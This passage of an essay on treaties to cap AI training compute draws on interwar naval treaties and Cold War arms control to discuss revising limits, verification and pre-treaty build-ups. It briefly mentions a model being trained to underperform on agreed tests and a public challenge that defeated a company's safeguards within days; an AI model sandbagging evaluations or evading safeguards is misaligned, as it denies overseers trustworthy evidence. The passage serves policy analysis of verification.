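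The other method, in Article 25, required notice and talks. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship beyond the limits, a member could announce exactly how it meant to depart from them and why. All the members then had three months to agree on the smallest departure that would do. Any agreement was binding, but without one each member was free to depart after the three months. According to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, President Roosevelt had wanted an escape clause in case Japan exceeded the limits. Article 25 therefore probably made the treaty easier for the United States to sign.

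In February 1938 Japan refused to tell the United States what it was building. It said, as quoted by ibiblio, that sharing such information would not bring about fair disarmament without limits on the size of fleets. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reported that Japan also denied that its silence meant it was building oversized ships. Britain and the United States suspected that it was, and gave notice that spring. Japan had in fact started the 64,000-ton *Yamato* the previous November.

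On 30 June 1938 the three members raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, effective the same day. Duff Cooper, who had succeeded Hoare, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on, according to Hansard (1938). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would too. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, and the Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). Italy, which had declined to sign in 1936, accepted the new limit in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

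The three months of talks preserved the 16-inch gun limit, which the spring notices had also threatened, according to Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*. The clauses therefore preserved an agreement among countries that still wanted one. They could do nothing about Japan, whose refusal to take part had caused both increases, and the new limit was still 19,000 tons below the *Yamato*. By then the treaty restricted only the size of each ship, not the number of ships. The clauses also allowed only increases, since any reduction had to wait for a conference planned for 1941. By 1941 Europe was at war, and Article 24 let members at war suspend their obligations.

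### When the limit has to fall

An outsider could also create pressure to raise the limits in an AI agreement, but the more constant pressure is to lower them. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a compute limit must fall to keep the same effect.

The simplest method is a formula in the treaty. If the original limit is T₀ and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the limit after *t* years would be T₀ / *g*ᵗ. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP:

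| Years after signing | Limit if the treaty assumes threefold progress | Limit if it assumes tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²¹ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ |

A formula can adjust the limit without another vote, but its drafters have to guess the rate of progress. If they assume threefold progress a year and the true rate is tenfold, the limit is 37 times too loose after three years. If they make the opposite mistake, it is 37 times too strict and bans harmless work.

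Periodic reviews avoid the need to guess future progress, but they can come too late. The 1922 naval treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical and scientific developments, according to the National Library of New Zealand. If progress tripled what a fixed limit allowed each year, the limit would allow about 6,600 times as much after eight years.

A permanent technical body could act much faster. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, its Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the number of chips that owners may keep unmonitored and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. Monitoring permitted training runs would give its staff evidence of whether models were improving at the same FLOP. But a change made this way would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the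 United States or China could block approval. A developer whose run was blocked by the new limit might therefore only need to wait a month.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reverses that last step. It requires a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, unless the developer can show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. No single country can block a change, because the Council needs a large majority to object.

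The EU's threshold is only partly comparable to a limit in a treaty between rivals. EU members have accepted that others can outvote them, and crossing the threshold triggers duties without banning anything. The Commission also has to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, which could mean raising it as ordinary models grow, whereas a treaty meant to freeze capability would have to lower its limit.

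Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which chips enforce the agreed rules. Each new set of rules would need a digital signature from every approver, probably a few major states or blocs, and would expire after perhaps three months. If no new rules had arrived by then, the chips would lock. To keep a disagreement from locking the chips, a majority of approvers could extend the current rules.

Deadlock would then hurt every state that kept the controls intact, but a state that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which version they run, or that the signing devices could number each update so that no state could issue two at once.

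Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. Users would not have to fear abusive new rules, but the system could not respond to new evidence of danger. Loosening is the wrong direction for a training limit, unless the first rules ban all large computations and exceptions are added later. Even then, they acknowledge, better methods could eventually make computations below the threshold dangerous.

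| Method | Who changes the limit | What happens if governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Nobody, since the treaty fixes the schedule | The limit keeps falling |
| Technical body, with later approval | The Director-General | The old limit returns after thirty days |
| Executive body, unless governments object | The Commission | The new limit takes effect |
| All parties sign, and rules expire | Every approver | A majority extends the old rules, or the chips lock |

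### Why each revision becomes a negotiation

Suppose the leader has already trained a model at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the follower plans to do so in six months. If the limit fell to 10²³ now, the leader could keep running its model and the follower could not lawfully match it. The follower would have good reason to veto the cut or ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips. If the follower had trained its model first, the leader would have the same reason to delay the cut.

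A veto gives a government more power when the limit loosens by itself. If progress is tenfold a year, a government that refuses to lower the limit for six months roughly triples what the limit permits, without having to persuade anyone. The government least worried about AI can hold out longest. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver must agree, the most risk-tolerant one effectively sets the level of safety.

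The usual alternative is to require *k* out of *n* votes, so a state can block a change alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on holding that many, because the others could otherwise write rules that slowed one country's chips. They think states might still accept majority decisions if they were unsure who would end up in the minority. The United States and China are unlikely to be that unsure, because they have a fairly good idea of who is ahead.

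If the limit falls each year unless every party agrees to stop it, a state that wants a delay has to offer the others something in return. Governments could base the schedule on a cautious estimate of progress, perhaps threefold a year, and let a technical body make deeper temporary cuts. They would still have to negotiate the schedule, but only once.

No schedule can run indefinitely, however, because within roughly two to four years the limit would fall to a level that unmonitored chips could reach in about a week. The parties therefore also need terms for ending the limits.

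### When to relax the limits, and how to leave

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what exit terms a cap on training compute should have. He assumes the cap covers NATO members and China, with some weaker AI states outside it. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the treaty because it had done its job. Their exit terms mainly dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

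Finke judges a condition for relaxing the limits by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. *Accuracy*: it reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it.
2. *Preservation of sovereignty*: states keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes.
3. *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. *Precedent*: similar terms have worked before.

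He grades seven options against them:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing | Medium | Low | High | Medium (low in his text) |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
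| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness means safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It scores best on the most important criterion but is hard to turn into a test. Finke gives the example of a company that hired people to defeat its model's safeguards. In 3,000 hours, none found a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for relaxing limits, it would have relaxed them because of false reassurance.

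A council of experts could judge progress instead, but governments might not accept its view of which risks matter most. A record without incidents is weak evidence that the limits can safely be lifted, because it comes from models that the limits have held back. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. If the agreement ended only once a global project was in place, any country whose membership was essential could prolong the agreement by staying out.

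Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then need to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which left binding cuts to a protocol two years later, but he wants the restrictions in force from the start. He does not grade this option for accuracy, his most important criterion, because the conditions do not exist yet.

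A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose the period by imagining an outsider that had just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and was starting to build a data centre. Companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members would have time to stay ahead. Most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. If no outsider could plausibly catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

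His reasoning suits a high limit better than a low one. At 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider with a modest data centre could finish a training run in days, and a departing member with a large data centre could pass the limit within hours after its notice period ends. Under a low limit, the notice period should depend on how long the other members would need to respond.

The five-year end date is a bigger problem, because the agreement lapses unless the parties agree to extend it. A state that expects to win an unrestricted race can wait for it to expire, and Finke warns that developers who doubt it will be renewed may spend the time preparing to expand.

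In the earlier worked example, the declining state would have reason to attack about three periods before the limits ended. War is worth 6 to it, and its rival's chance of winning jumps to 0.7 when the limits end. Even if the rival gives up the whole prize until then, peace is worth about 6.06 to the declining state with four periods to go, but only 5.63 with three. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would make each shift smaller, provided that the parties agree on the first step well before the end date.

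## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A schedule for changing a limit reassures rivals only if each can tell whether the other is following it. Inspectors could check by counting the chips in a data centre, but they would learn other things there too. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this side effect is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

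### Why proof can be dangerous

The usual explanation for failed arms talks is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, think this is incomplete, because an honest state could let the other side look wherever it liked. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond by arming too or by attacking. A deal to prevent this has to meet two requirements:

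- *Transparency*: the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay.
- *Security*: the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned.

If spies and satellites provide enough transparency, two states can make a "closed deal" without inspections. Otherwise, one has to let the other inspect it. If the inspecting state needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, no deal is possible.

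The earlier worked example shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose the monitoring state would win a war today with probability 0.7, and secret arming would raise its rival's chance from 0.3 to 0.7. Arming costs the rival 0.1 of the prize per period, and a period is the time the monitoring state needs to notice and respond. Coe and Vaynman's conditions then give these limits:

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in a period | Lowest acceptable chance of detecting it in a period | Highest chance of winning that inspections may give the monitoring state |
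|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 0.81 |
| 40% | 57% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 89% | 0.71 |

The faster a state can arm, the closer inspections have to be and the less secret information they can be allowed to reveal. The middle column gives the requirement if inspectors learn nothing militarily useful, so the real requirement would be higher. A training run that finished before a rival could respond would belong near the bottom of the table.

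### The cases and the replies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. Washington was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

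Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships because spies and newspapers would notice anything so large and slow to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, since a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how small British stocks were, and so how little Britain's promise to help defend France was worth.

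In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed inspecting only one production facility, with a sensor that could recognise the banned missile type without revealing the details of others. This allowed the two countries to agree on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated the medium-range missiles.

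Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also did not survey every negotiation, so the cases support the theory without showing how often it holds.

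Other scholars emphasise different obstacles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states mostly restrict weapons that are not especially valuable to them. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, examines how domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. These arguments are compatible with the theory, which explains why states may fail to make a deal that would benefit them both.

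### What an inspector would need to see

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector must see | What that could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory output, delivery records and every large data centre | Site locations, how fast the state could expand, which sites serve the military |
| Size of a training run | What the chips are computing, and for how long | Training methods, code, perhaps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and military work on the same chips |
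| Model capabilities | Test results for every powerful model | The weights, if inspectors hold a copy, and which attacks the model could carry out |
| Research | Experiments, and who is working on what | The methods themselves |

### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to count, because few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips. Only three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Most of the secrets they saw would be commercial. Inspecting China's own factories would be harder, because Beijing would have to admit foreigners to an industry it is building to escape American controls.

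Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would reduce the number untraced to about a million. But inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

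These results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out that a state was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap co-wrote a plan for limiting AI, so these doubts do not come from an opponent of limits.

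### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show how their owners use them. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might need logs of chip use, network traffic and samples of the training itself. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that this information could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

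Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off without looking at the work done on them, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard this check as a reliable last resort. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that would report only whether a state had complied, though the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one. Petrie and colleagues propose using the chips themselves instead. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a security processor, which would record the chip's work and sign statements about it with a secret key. The processors in a data centre could then certify that a model took less than a certain amount of FLOP without revealing the exact figure or the code. Opening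 the case would erase the key.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that could work with existing chips. In one, devices on the cables between chips would copy the traffic and compare it with the work the owner had declared. In the other, power meters would help estimate how much computing a site had done. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small, trusted set of chips to see whether that work was genuine and accounted for the total.

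A government would also have to trust whoever made the monitoring equipment. Observers have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and Beijing could suspect an American security processor of hiding similar flaws. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ, so that neither bloc could exploit a flaw in its own processor alone. Both would still have to trust the case around the processors, which might require putting one bloc's case inside the other's.

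Someone could also tamper with the devices during manufacture, so Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take a random sample and examine it thoroughly. If the inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all devices and a cheat has altered *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If inspectors examine 1 chip in 1,000 and 1,000 chips have been altered, the chance of examining at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. (The source's footnote mislabels this as the chance that *none* is sampled.) The chance is 95% for 3,000 altered chips and about 10% for 100. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise half, the 63% falls to 39%.

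Sampling therefore works best against violations that need many altered chips, such as a large secret training run. It gives little protection against model theft, which Aarne and Petrie think may take only one compromised device. They propose other safeguards during production, including cameras and a representative of each major bloc at every facility.

### Testing models and questioning researchers

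Petrie and colleagues also suggest that secure chips could run agreed tests on a model and report the result without revealing the weights. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had trained the model to underperform, which Petrie and colleagues consider very difficult without exposing the rest of the training. A rival could learn something useful even from the result alone, such as whether a state's best model can break into a particular kind of network.

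Inspectors checking compliance with limits on research would often need to see the secret itself, since they could hardly tell whether a new training method was forbidden without understanding it. They could instead interview researchers or rely on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and interviews relatively simple, because neither needs new technology. Nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A small research team has fewer people who might talk than a large training project.

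### What exists in 2026

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence | In use in other fields, with uncertain results for AI |
| On-site inspectors and cameras | Routine in nuclear inspection, and untried for an AI treaty |
| Satellite searches for data centres | Work for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Tracking every chip from the factory | Feasible with today's few suppliers, but still a proposal |
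| Chips that certify their own work | Some security features are on sale, but the full system is a design |
| Cable devices and power meters | Mostly designs that researchers have yet to build or test against determined cheats |
| Security processors from both blocs | A design |

Even when the parts exist, the full system can be far from ready. AI chips with confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it, were on sale in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote that those versions did not yet support work spread across several chips, which a large training run requires, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known sites as unfinished.

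### The sceptics' case

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity because it has many civilian uses and private companies do most of the development. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how combining civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley uses their work to contrast a missile silo, which is easy to recognise, with a fermenter that might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places large AI sites between the two. The buildings are conspicuous, but the same chips can run a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence, so an inspector looking for a banned training run may come across military work.

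Daley also doubts that better technology will solve the problem. Software that is better at spotting a banned run in monitoring data is also better at extracting other secrets from the same data, perhaps years later. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics inside the rival state can then use that doubt to demand more access. Daley thinks an agreement needs channels that separate the proof of compliance from everything else, but he says it is conjecture that anyone can build them well enough to resist a hostile government.

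Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that a state will punish any cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claims that Washington usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If so, inspections would deter cheating less than their model implies.

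### Which limits look checkable now

A freeze on new chips from known factories looks the easiest to check. Inspectors at the factories would see little about how anyone uses the chips. China would have to admit the inspectors, but that is much less intrusive than opening its military data centres.

A ceiling on training runs is easier to check if it is high. Based on the training times given earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves some time for a whistleblower or a spy to report it. The same site could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a day. A low ceiling therefore requires inspectors to find nearly every hidden site before anyone uses it, and they are worse at this than at monitoring known sites or tracking new chips. Each time governments lowered the ceiling to keep up with better algorithms, smaller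 sites could break it.

At declared sites, governments could enforce either ceiling today only by accepting intrusive inspectors or switching chips off. They could not use a more private method until the cable devices or certifying chips are ready.

A parity ratio is harder to check than a freeze because a few hundred thousand hidden chips could change it noticeably. Limits on model capabilities and research are the hardest to check. A government could prove that its researchers had obeyed a ban only by revealing much of what they knew.

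## Whether the prospect of a cap starts a rush to build

A freeze on new chips may be the easiest limit to check, but governments would anticipate it. If an agreement bases each state's allowance on the chips it already has, every chip a state installs before the count raises its allowance for as long as the agreement lasts.

The *baseline date* is the day of the count. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 50, and both can guess that a treaty is coming.

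| What happens before signing | Leader's allowance | Follower's allowance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| The follower adds 25 | 100 | 75 | 1.33 |
| Both add 25 | 125 | 75 | 1.67 |
| The follower adds 25 and the leader adds 50 | 150 | 75 | 2.0 |
| The follower adds 25, but the baseline date falls before it did | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |

In the fourth case the leader regains its old advantage, but the two states now have 225 units in total instead of 150. In the last case the follower has to switch off 25 units it has just paid for, so it would have done better not to build them.

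Besides seeking a larger quota, a state may build early to gain a *bargaining chip* to trade away in the talks, or a hidden reserve that would help it break out of the treaty later. It has to show what it has built to get a quota or use a bargaining chip, but it has to hide a reserve.

### The *Mutsu* and the British paper ships

The United States came to the Washington naval conference of 1921 with fifteen unfinished capital ships, part of a programme that The Spectator (1921) described as ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Congress had approved the programme in 1916, five years before anyone proposed a ratio, so it cannot have been trying to enlarge a quota. The ships enlarged the American quota anyway, because the American method counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done.

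Britain's behaviour looks more deliberate. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, historians agree that Britain formalised its orders for four huge new ships a few weeks before the conference purely as a bargaining chip, and the Treasury did not intend to pay for them. The American proposal, printed with the opening speeches of Harding and Hughes, still credited Britain with giving up 172,000 tons by abandoning them.

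A single ship finished near the deadline can cause a dispute, as Japan's *Mutsu* did. The Americans listed it among the ships under construction that Japan should scrap, but Japan replied that it was already in service. Naval Gazing (2018), a history blog, says that the *Mutsu* had joined the fleet a few weeks earlier and that schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of it. Construction had begun in 1918, so at most Japan hurried the last stages.

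The talks deadlocked over the *Mutsu* on 30 November. Hughes, Katō Tomosaburō and the British delegate Arthur Balfour settled the matter at private meetings in mid-December. Japan kept the ship and agreed to scrap an older battleship instead. The United States would finish two more ships, and Britain would build two new ones and scrap four old ones. The British government later told Parliament that it had no alternative if the ratio was to hold, according to Hansard (1922).

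Keeping the *Mutsu* therefore added five modern battleships to the total Hughes had proposed. The ceiling rose by 5% for all three countries, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. Japan's limit stayed at 60% of the American and British limits. Its position in the newest ships got worse, because Hughes's plan would have left Japan and the United States with one each, while the compromise left Japan with two and the United States with three. Finishing the *Mutsu* gained Japan a ship but did not improve its ratio, because its rivals were still negotiating and could demand more ships too.

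Construction progress also decided which American ships survived. Hughes first wanted to complete the *Washington*, then chose the *West Virginia* because the United States had spent more on it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922* records that the *Washington* was nearly 76% complete when work stopped, two days after the treaty was signed. The builders had kept working throughout the talks. The navy sank the hull as a gunnery target in 1924.

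### Weapons as bargaining chips

In 1967 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defences. Moscow refused. The United States went ahead with its own missile defences, and within five years the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, argues that American building helped change Moscow's mind, both then and in the 1980s.

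The clearest example in the 1980s was in Europe. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy almost 600 American medium-range missiles there, but not until 1983, to leave time for talks. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived and returned in 1985. In 1987 it agreed with the United States to scrap the whole category.

An article from December 1982 by someone who had been involved in the earlier talks reached the opposite conclusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* says that supporters had called virtually every strategic weapon of the 1970s a bargaining chip, and that the United States had deployed all of them in quantity except missile defences. Cruise missiles were supposed to be chips too, and by then the Pentagon planned to buy more than 8,500. The later record is more mixed:

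| Weapon | What the United States did with it |
|---|---|
| Nationwide missile defence | Gave it up in 1972 in return for matching Soviet limits |
| Cruise missiles on aircraft and ships | Kept them |
| Medium-range missiles in Europe | Deployed them from 1983, then scrapped them under the 1987 treaty |
| MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads | Deployed 50, and cancelled a version that would have moved by rail |
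| Midgetman, a small missile on road vehicles | Cancelled it before deployment |

Cooper credits the 1991 START treaty with the last two results. That probably overstates the treaty's effect, because Congress had already limited the MX to 50 missiles in 1985, and the United States cancelled Midgetman after the Soviet Union had broken up.

Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts the whole theory. She points out that the Soviet Union had other reasons to negotiate, including its budget, technological limits and domestic politics, and thinks American spending may sometimes have been unnecessary. Cooper replies that Moscow agreed to resume talks in January 1985, before the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev took power. This reply works well for the return to talks but less well for the 1987 treaty, which Gorbachev signed.

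Governments seem most willing to trade away things they were already struggling to keep. The missile defence programme barely got through the Senate, and the British Treasury would not have paid for Britain's new ships. AI chips don't fit this pattern well because they earn money for their owners, so a state that bought them to trade away in negotiations would probably end up keeping them.

Calling a weapon a bargaining chip can also keep a weak programme going. Scoville (1977) complained that the bargaining-chip argument had become the most effective justification for weapons, especially those of doubtful military value.

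### Testing before a ban

Nuclear testing in 1958 came closer to a rush before a deadline. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States used the ten weeks' notice to carry out another 37 tests. It carried out 77 that year, compared with 32 in 1957. The Soviet Union, which had announced its own halt in March, started testing again at the end of September and finished on 3 November.

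The moratorium that followed was an informal pledge, which the Soviet Union abandoned in 1961. On 30 August it announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. A series that large takes more than two days to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have prepared it while the moratorium was in force. The United States was less ready and carried out only about ten tests that year.

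The American military learned from this. When the Senate approved the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the government promised to keep its laboratories strong, continue testing underground and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Scoville cites the ban as an example of an agreement becoming the basis for expanded programmes.

France and China both tested nuclear weapons shortly before the comprehensive test ban of 1996, to gain knowledge they could keep after signing. France ended a three-year pause to carry out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, partly to collect data for computer simulations, then closed its Pacific test site and signed. China tested four times in 1995 and 1996, the last time eight weeks before signing.

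Under a ceiling on training runs, the equivalent of a last test would be a last large model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running models trained before it took effect. On the training times given earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 12 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling. A developer with a run already prepared could finish it between the treaty's announcement and the day it took effect. The advantage would fade as training methods improved, but even if their efficiency rose tenfold each year, a model trained under the ceiling would take about two years to catch up.

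### Are states already hoarding chips?

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile compute as a hidden reserve, so that they would still have unmonitored AI after the ban. He gives no example of a state doing this.

Export controls have produced something similar on a smaller scale. By August 2023, several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American rules. Those rules came in October and covered the chips. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing equipment, also rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as Dutch restrictions took effect. ASML said it was mainly delivering old orders. These buyers feared losing their supply altogether, so the cases show that companies respond to an expected cut-off but provide little evidence of whether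 a state would build to win a quota.

It would be hard to tell whether the prospect of a cap is contributing to the present growth in data centres. Companies are building to serve customers and outdo competitors, and a government that wanted a larger baseline would only have to encourage them. Construction figures would not reveal that motive.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile, and Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. Both points weaken the case for building a hidden reserve, because inspectors at the factories would stop its owner from replacing chips as they failed. They do much less to weaken the case for rushing to build for a quota. If the treaty allows owners to replace worn-out chips, the extra 25 units in the example would last only a few years, but their owner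 would keep the right to replace them.

### Taking the reward away

| Remedy | Effect on building for a quota | Effect on building a bargaining chip | Effect on a hidden reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline date in the past | Removes the gain | Small | None |
| Immediate standstill | Stops it during the talks | Stops it during the talks | None |
| Equal limits | Removes the gain | Small | None |
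| Declared stocks | Makes a past baseline usable | Small | Turns undeclared chips into a violation |
| Fast talks | Leaves less time | Leaves less time | Leaves less time |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set its baseline date in the past, at the end of 1966, so no country could become a recognised nuclear-weapon state with a quick explosion. It was easy to establish who had tested by then, but it would be much harder to establish how many chips China had on a given day. Estimates for the end of 2025 vary nearly twofold, and the gap between the lowest and the highest is larger than any estimate of Huawei's output for that year. China could therefore gain more by winning a dispute over its baseline count than by building chips for a year.

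Governments would narrow that argument by starting to keep records now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that they begin tracking existing chips at once, including resales, and offer tax incentives to small owners who move their chips into large data centres. Barnett would also require companies to report their hardware stockpiles, and suggests that Washington and Beijing tell each other where their main data centres are. A declaration is more likely to be honest if nobody yet knows whether it will become a baseline. But China would also have to declare smuggled chips, which could expose smuggling routes, and it might do so only if the United States promised not to act on the information.

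A standstill works best without notice. For cruisers and other smaller ships, the American proposal of 1921 let countries finish only those they had begun by 11 November, the day before Hughes announced it. Eisenhower gave ten weeks' notice of the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which led to a rush of tests. Negotiators on AI would also have to decide what counts as begun. If the follower's 25 extra units were in half-built data centres and the treaty counted them at half, as Hughes counted half-built battleships, the follower's allowance would be 62.5 and the ratio would be 1.6.

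The harder problem is getting both sides to accept a standstill. Cooper describes how the superpowers swapped positions on a nuclear freeze. In 1967 the United States was ahead and proposed one, and the Soviet Union, which was catching up, refused. By the early 1980s Moscow favoured a freeze and President Reagan opposed it because he thought it would lock in a Soviet advantage. A side that is catching up in AI would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had in 1967.

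Equal limits remove the incentive to build for a larger quota, because a state's allowance doesn't depend on what it already has. But a state above the limit has to give something up, and may build more beforehand so that it has more to offer.

Cooper himself recommends that the United States deploy 25 to 50 more warheads on its existing missiles while proposing a treaty with Russia and China. This signal is small and countable. A similar signal in AI would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth, and a rival could easily take it for the start of a rush.

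The length of the talks matters as much as their terms. The Washington conference took twelve weeks from Hughes's speech to the signing. If the follower in the example adds 25 units a year and the leader adds none, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8 in that time. The first round of SALT lasted two and a half years, long enough for the United States to begin putting multiple warheads on its missiles. In that time, the follower in the example would overtake the leader.

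Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, which is to ban chip production entirely if nobody can track new chips. Every stock would then shrink as chips wore out, so rushing to build would not secure a permanent share. But the last chips made before the ban would be the most valuable while they lasted, and the world would also lose the ordinary uses of new chips.
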